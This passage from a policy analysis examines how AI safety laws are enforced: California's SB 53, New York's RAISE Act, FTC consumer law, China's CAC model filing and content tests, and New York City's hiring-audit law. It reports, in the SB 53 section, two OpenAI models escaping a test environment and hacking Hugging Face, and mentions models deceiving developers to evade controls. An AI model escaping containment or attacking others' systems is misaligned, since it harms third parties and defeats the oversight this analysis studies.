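Companies can still dispute what counts as a new model. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had carried out more evaluations. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. SB 53 also requires a report for a "substantially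 modified" model, but each large developer decides which changes are substantial and must explain in its framework how it does so.

SB 53 gives special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. It covers them when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025) criticises the narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects them if they report a legal violation. An engineer outside the safety team has less protection when reporting a danger that involves no legal violation.

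The late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. However, SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost more than $1 million.

### The hack that California's law missed

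The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to bring it out.

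In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). No physical harm was reported. The fourth category of incident came closest to applying, but it required a showing of both deception and increased catastrophic risk. The late amendments may have made the difference, because they limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

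Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to leave incidents like the Hugging Face hack outside the law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, but not a model that had escaped and not yet threatened anyone else's systems.

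SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about internal use, which it explicitly requires frameworks to cover. A company that failed to apply a safeguard it had promised for an unreleased model could therefore be in breach even if no reportable incident followed.

### Ten posts to enforce the law

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed eight posts and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, and two posts and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services. In March, staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee recommended leaving both proposals open, according to the committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

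The Department of Justice also asked for eight posts when it estimated its needs in 2025, covering attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. It wanted money for outside consultants too, and said it could not do the work without extra funding. It did not list machine-learning engineers, so it would probably have to hire consultants to judge whether a company's tests were sound.

The ten posts would cost about $2.8 million a year, less than a third of CAISI's budget. California needs less money than CAISI because SB 53 does not require it to test models, but it still needs staff who can understand the companies' reports.

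The Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the state's response to disasters, though it also oversees a cybersecurity centre. At least one AI policy specialist, Michael Chen, has joined the office since working on a Carnegie Endowment report about implementing SB 53 while at Oxford.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. The statute, SB 53, relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company's records. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists,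 whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Other California law lets the Attorney General subpoena documents during an investigation, and SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. But the Attorney General needs a reason to open an investigation, and companies choose what to include in the published documents that might provide one.

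The public will learn little from the state's own reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of incidents, but only with anonymized, aggregated information. SB 53 creates no register of covered developers or models. By January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which companies it covers.

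### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. New York cannot enforce the law until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

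New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It is stricter about reporting deadlines and penalties. The version Hochul announced in December gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

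New York's RAISE Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this office can make rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules under SB 53 only to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting standards. If the New York office's power extends to the content of frameworks, it could tell companies how specific their thresholds have to be, so the law would depend less on what each company chooses to promise.

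The new office will share enforcement with New York's Attorney General, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. Its parent department has long supervised banks and insurers that would rather not disclose their problems, but these companies are very different from AI developers. It is not yet clear how many people the office will employ or whether they will be able to assess a frontier model. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

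### The first alleged breach

On 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three hacking evaluations.

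Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. OpenAI's framework calls for models with this rating to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before deploying the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

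OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said it had intended to require the safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the hacking rating alone was enough to require the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

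OpenAI's argument about autonomy is also open to question. The company concedes in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card also says that CAISI's testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. CAISI's experts may have guided the model, so this doesn't prove that it was autonomous, but an investigator would want to see their records.

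If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI has conceded much of the rest. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use did not work in real time and could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the kind of safeguards report its framework uses. The Attorney General would have to settle several questions to decide the case.

| Question | Public evidence | What the Attorney General would still need |
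|---|---|---|
| Which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 on 5 February? | The published Preparedness Framework | Confirmation that this version applied |
| Did a High hacking rating alone trigger the safeguards? | The framework's wording; OpenAI's later explanation | Drafts and staff guidance from before the release |
| If autonomy was also necessary, did the model have it? | Substitute tests; CAISI's observations | Full test results and the minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
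| Did OpenAI use the model widely inside the company? | Its description of monitoring internal use | Dated usage records |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | OpenAI's account of its monitoring | Details of any other safeguards, and an expert to judge them |

The second question is mainly legal, and the Attorney General's staff are well equipped to answer it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but they also hesitate to penalise conduct that a rule did not clearly forbid, so it is hard to predict which principle they would apply. The third question requires technical skill that the proposed posts may not provide.

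OpenAI's good faith might not protect it, because SB 53 excuses false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading could still lower the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it appears not to have brought a case under SB 53 since. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the Hugging Face hack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework.

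### Whether companies write vaguer frameworks

If ambiguity helps a company defend itself, making frameworks enforceable gives companies a reason to write them vaguely, since breaches of exact promises are the easiest to detect. In August 2025, the month before Newsom signed SB 53, xAI's framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could spot the conflict only because xAI had published a number, and under SB 53 the same number could expose a company to a penalty.

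The best evidence for the objection is the response to SB 53 by Anthropic, which supported the law. According to Gallagher, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law just before it took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If Gallagher's description is right, an investigator who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would learn little about whether it had kept its more demanding promises.

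Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which campaigned for SB 53. A more innocent explanation is that companies often keep legal documents separate from policies they expect to revise. But the effect on enforcement is the same whatever Anthropic's motive.

The law is harder to blame for the wider weakening of safety frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put "enormous" pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, pointed to competitors that were pressing ahead. Both described difficulties in keeping the promise that would exist without SB 53. OpenAI's request for a stronger law shows that companies do not always push for weaker rules, though the request came only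 after a serious embarrassment.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the objection, because at least one leading developer has given the state a thinner document than its voluntary policy. Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards, as in accounting. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. These positions are compatible if the body consists of technical experts, but no such body exists yet.

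### Consumer-protection law and voluntary promises

Even if a company leaves its strongest commitments out of the framework that SB 53 requires, the law still prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. The Attorney General could sue a large developer for claiming to follow a voluntary policy that it knew it had abandoned.

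Federal consumer law works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, it looks for claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no law required them to publish. It can also demand documents during an investigation, which the outsiders who scored the White House commitments could not do.

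To act against a company for breaking a safety promise, the FTC would first need a definite claim, such as "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before release". It would then have to show that the claim was false and that it mattered to customers. Showing that it mattered is easiest if the company repeats the promise in its marketing. A pledge to governments at a summit may never have influenced anyone's decision to buy.

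So far the FTC's best-known AI cases have concerned exaggerated claims about products. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and in 2025 against Workado, which claimed that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy when tests found 53%. These cases establish that claims about AI need evidence, but neither concerned whether a frontier developer had kept a promise about catastrophic risk. The FTC can also usually seek fines only after a company violates an order already obtained against it.

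States have their own consumer laws and may be more willing to use them against frontier developers. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit alleges that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT, including to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. It focuses on harm to ordinary users rather than catastrophic risk, but a win would encourage other states to treat safety claims as part of what a company sells.

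### The federal bills of 2026

Congress could strengthen these state laws or override them. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law replace state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement that companies publish safety frameworks or have them verified. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals that take the opposite approach, as Transformer explained in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

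Three federal proposals differ in how closely the government would supervise developers. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require AI companies to host government evaluators, in the kind of position that METR's staff hold at Anthropic by invitation. That act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As of 4 December, Congress had passed none of them.

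## China's filing system: testing before launch and removing undeclared services

Since 2023, China has required something close to the prior approval in Senator Schiff's bill. Companies must declare their generative AI services (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) before offering them to the Chinese public, and officials test the underlying models before launch. The officials are mainly concerned with what a chatbot might say, rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

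### A broad duty and a compulsory declaration

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) impose duties as broad as many voluntary commitments. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and make their output more accurate. But Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means almost any public chatbot, to undergo a security assessment and complete a filing.

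Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give inspectors technical help. Many penalties come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws do not cover a violation, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can also have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

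The measures exempt AI that companies and universities develop or use without offering it to the public in mainland China. Unlike California's SB 53, they do not cover internal use, and they would not have applied to the unreleased models that broke out of test environments in summer 2026.

Article 17 does not require companies to wait for approval. It refers to an older register for recommendation algorithms, which companies could join up to ten working days after launch. Scholars have therefore disagreed about whether China licenses generative AI or merely registers it. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. They said that the older registration is largely a formality, but that the CAC had added a second, much harder procedure for generative AI, in which officials withheld acceptance until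 they were satisfied with the model. The second procedure is therefore effectively a licence, though it is not called one. A chapter in *Cybersecurity 2026* from the law firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes a "dual filing" requirement.

### Filing and registration

The second procedure has two tracks. A company that offers its own model to the public must complete a filing, which the national CAC approves. A company whose product directly calls a model already approved this way, for instance through an API, only has to register with the local office. Guangzhou's guide for applicants exempts registrations from the safety assessment report, the most demanding document in a filing.

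| Date | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals come from three reports of previous announcements: Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

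One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and apply again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell which companies keep having to reapply, or why.

### From application to filing number

Guangzhou's guide sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts its provincial cyberspace office and obtains a form.
2. It gathers the required material, including its training data sources, rules for labelling data, blocked keywords and test questions.
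3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and prepares test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it or the paperwork and resubmits.
6. The national CAC repeats the review and either issues a filing number or sends the company back to apply again.

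The company must give officials some test accounts with its added moderation and some without. Officials can then tell whether the model itself gives acceptable answers or depends on a filter to catch unacceptable ones. Western testers usually have to negotiate for this kind of access.

Companies may hire an outside assessor for the third step, but almost none had done so by 2024, according to Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. Some lawyers said the CAC also contracted out its own tests, but they did not identify the contractors. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models or only forwarded documents to Beijing. Guangdong, which includes Guangzhou, evidently does test models, but other provinces may not.

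The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. The CAC approved about 50 filings a month on average from January to October 2026, so 100 to 250 successful applications were probably in progress at any time. Officials can handle so many because checking answers to set questions takes far less work per model than the British institute's search for dangerous abilities.

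### Passing or failing the national standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets measurable criteria for the vague duties. It is officially a recommendation, but companies follow it to prepare for the filing.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subverting the state, harming the national image and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in sensitive fields such as medicine.

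The company writes its own banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them. The table gives the minimum sizes and pass marks, with results for an imaginary model.

| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 908 safe (90.8%): pass |
| Safe answers, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 915 safe (91.5%): pass |
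| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 284 refused (94.7%): fail |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused (5.0%): pass |

The third test requires 285 refusals (95% of 300), and the model is one short. A model has to meet every criterion in this part of the standard, so this one fails the assessment of its output despite passing the other three tests.

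In the fourth test, the model has to answer at least 95% of questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. This means a company can't pass with a model that refuses anything sensitive.

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so it is stricter than it may look. A more serious weakness is that it is an average across all risks. The bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so a sample of 1,000 might include about 25 on promoting terrorism. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same flaw. Of 300 questions the model should refuse, only 12 might concern a given risk, and a model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would pass with 96%.

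A model can also pass by luck. One that refuses 93% of forbidden questions in the long run should fail, but it has about a one in ten chance of passing on a sample of 300. The standard doesn't limit how many samples a company can draw, and with seven samples that model would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once.

The percentages also depend on judgements that are hard to make precise. For example, someone has to decide whether an answer harms the national image before counting it, and under the standard the company writes the rules for that decision.

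Officials can compensate for these weaknesses because they run their own tests and can ask for better results. The technology company NetEase reported that provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the draft standard did. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to aim for a refusal rate of 97%. NetEase helped draft the final standard and sells compliance services, so it benefits if companies think the process is demanding. But its account fits what the lawyers said about repeated rounds of testing.

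### What the tests leave out

The standard focuses mainly on content control. Of the 1,130 questions it assigns to particular risks, 850 concern discrimination or political and other prohibited content. The bank of questions that a model should refuse need only cover these subjects.

The tests also consist of plain questions and answers. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft did not require red-teaming, so a model could pass even if a user could easily prompt it into giving a forbidden answer. The final version keeps the same method, but it tells companies to monitor for malicious inputs and regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. An assessor verifies the backdoor checks mainly by reading the company's records.

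Catastrophic risks have almost disappeared from these documents. A technical guide from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but gave no details. The draft standard dropped this passage three months later, and none of the 31 risks in the final standard replaces it. A company could include questions about weapons under national security but does not have to, and the standard does not call for elicitation to find abilities that ordinary questions miss.

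The CAC does not publish what it tests, so it may examine some of these dangers in private. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be the priority. CAISI, not the CAC, published hacking tests of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises about some of the missing subjects. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, which included red-teaming their models. The national standard does not mention these commitments, so a company can obtain a filing number without showing that it has kept them. 01.AI and Minimax never published the safety frameworks they had promised under the Seoul commitments, yet both helped draft the national standard, as did Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. These developers were evidently able to help write measurable criteria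 for the content rules that affect their launches.

### Finding services that nobody declared

Some companies may fail to declare a service because they don't realise they have to. The lawyers Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi, writing about filing in August 2026, say that businesses often give too little thought to whether they can launch a product as soon as they have connected it to a model.

Public lists make it easier to spot such products. The CAC tells every live application to display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. A user, competitor or inspector can look up the number, and a missing number is a reason to investigate.

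App stores can do the same check before a product reaches customers. Huawei has added a review of filings and AI labels to its store, according to the CAC's July 2026 notice on its latest campaign. The state needs far fewer inspectors this way, since a few stores handle many apps. Authorities also search the stores. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) describes a check of one store that found 35 apps collecting personal data illegally. That check concerned privacy, but inspectors could look for missing filings in the same way.

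The measures give users a right to complain, and in 2026 the CAC opened a special channel for reports about AI. Officials act on many of these complaints and reports in periodic campaigns.

The first phase of the three-month 2025 campaign targeted illegal AI applications and missing labels, according to China Daily (2025). The CAC said this phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content and closed nearly 3,700 accounts, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

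The next campaign, which began in April 2026, was much larger. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported at the time that the campaign would check whether large models were registered. By 6 July the CAC had reported acting against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, removing over six million pieces of content and penalising 26,000 accounts.

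Neither total shows how many undeclared services officials found, because both combine missing filings with other offences, such as weak moderation and missing labels. The 14,000 products were almost nine times the 1,586 services on the official lists at the end of June, but many of them may have been declared, or may have been small agents that did not need a separate entry.

In September the CAC reported removing 5.61 million pieces of content. Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) describes this as the total since the campaign began, which cannot be right if officials had already removed more than six million by July. The figure probably covers only the second phase, which targeted false information, impersonation and harm to children. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a similar total for content, along with 2,400 apps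 and 49,000 accounts removed or penalised.

The register contains better evidence that the campaign affected undeclared products. Local offices completed 68 registrations in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. New filings barely changed over the same periods, at 120, 124 and 133. Registration is for businesses that build on somebody else's model, which are the most likely to have launched without declaring their products. The rise could also reflect a growing number of products or offices clearing a backlog, but its timing fits a campaign that checked filings and involved app stores.

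### Changed models, false records and uneven provinces

A filing describes a model at the time of approval, but companies keep updating their models. The standard tells companies to repeat their internal assessment after an "important" update, but does not define the term. ChinaTalk found that the registers track families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear under one entry, and that few developers refiled when they updated a model in 2022 and 2023. The latest notice suggests that refiling is still rare. In September and October 2026, only one of the more than 1,100 services already on the list changed its filing information.

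A change that users can see is more likely to appear in a filing. In November Apple completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Companies can also mislead the reviewers. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited by Bit Wise, argued that developers could train on prohibited data and conceal it. Chinese lawyers agreed that the rules on the origin of training data were hard to enforce. The final standard addresses this by having assessors sample the data and check contracts and collection records. Assessors can still miss a false record if they have no independent evidence to compare it with. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly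 they release models.

Companies can avoid the process legally too. A company that sells only to other businesses may face fewer requirements, though officials sometimes treat its products as offered to the public. A developer can launch abroad while it waits for approval at home.

Enforcement varies between provinces. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, Beijing combined routine patrols with technical screening, Guangdong added on-site inspections and summoned companies for warnings, and Jiangsu opened its own complaints window. The national totals can depend heavily on one city. TechNode (2025) reported in June that Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts, equal to about three-quarters of the products and 85% of the content in the national totals announced 11 days later.

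Shanghai may have enforced the rules more strictly than other places, or counted differently. Location probably matters too, because the city directs platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, which have users all over China. A removal from one of these platforms can count as Shanghai's even if the developer is elsewhere. An undeclared service on a smaller platform in another province may be more likely to escape notice.

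The CAC has not published how many people review filings. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. It had approved 190 models by August of that year, and its list is now more than six times as long. The registration track reduces some of the CAC's workload by sending simpler products to local offices.

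The CAC has the power to inspect AI services, but it leaves much of the ongoing checking to companies. In September 2026, officials told the operators of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, four of the country's leading AI services, to check their own services for content harmful to children.

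## New York City's hiring-tool law and public algorithm registers: finding what was not declared

Since July 2023, a New York City law has regulated the automated tools that employers use to sort job applicants. The city has no public list of these tools like the one in China, where an inspector can look up a chatbot's filing number.

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

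### What a bias audit calculates

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate the tool's selection rate, the share of applicants it selects, for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. The auditor then divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. The table shows part of an audit for an imaginary employer.

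| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 125 | 45 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Native American | 15 | 4 | 27% | 0.67 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so this employer could comply by publishing the figures and keep using the tool.

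The auditor could also leave out the ratio for Native American applicants, because they make up less than 2% of the data. The rule has a statistical justification, since two more successful applicants would raise that ratio from 0.67 to 1.00, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

The calculation is simple, but the law specifies little about the evidence behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the training data or the tool's inner workings.

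### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere, tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any audits or notices the students had missed.

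They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

These figures look like mass disobedience, but the researchers explain why nobody can read them that way. An employer with no audit on its website may:

- not use an automated tool;
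- use one without having heard of the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be keeping it private;
- send its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have published the documents where hardly anyone would find them.

The first is plainly lawful, and so is sending notices directly to applicants. Using a tool while still looking for an auditor is a breach, as is withholding the audit results. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

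The third explanation causes the most trouble. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software but have different duties because their recruiters treat the scores differently. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is not covered.

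A zero in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments was also ambiguous, but every company they scored had made those commitments. In New York, nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so nobody can calculate what share comply.

Employers' published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began searching, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas.

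Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The researchers put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. Their data match what one would expect if employers were hiding bad audits, but cannot prove that they are.

The study's sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole city. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies. They searched in the first four months of enforcement, and more employers may have published audits since.

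### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies in the state, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had relied on complaints and had received two about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

The department is likely to receive few complaints. Its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used a tool without giving notice, but an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used. People who did suspect one had trouble reaching the department. The city's 311 helpline sent 75% of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller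 was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department's reviewers had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

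These 17 potential violations are evidence that the department checked badly, but they provide no information about undeclared tools. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample of 32 therefore excluded any employer that had not declared its tools.

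The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

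It defended this by saying there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak because the agency hardly looked for any. Its other argument, a lack of resources, is more persuasive. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

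Sources disagree about whether the department may search for breaches on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no proactive investigatory powers, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The auditors are probably right, since the department said it relied on complaints because of its budget, and its commissioner can issue subpoenas.

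### More staff and a new commissioner

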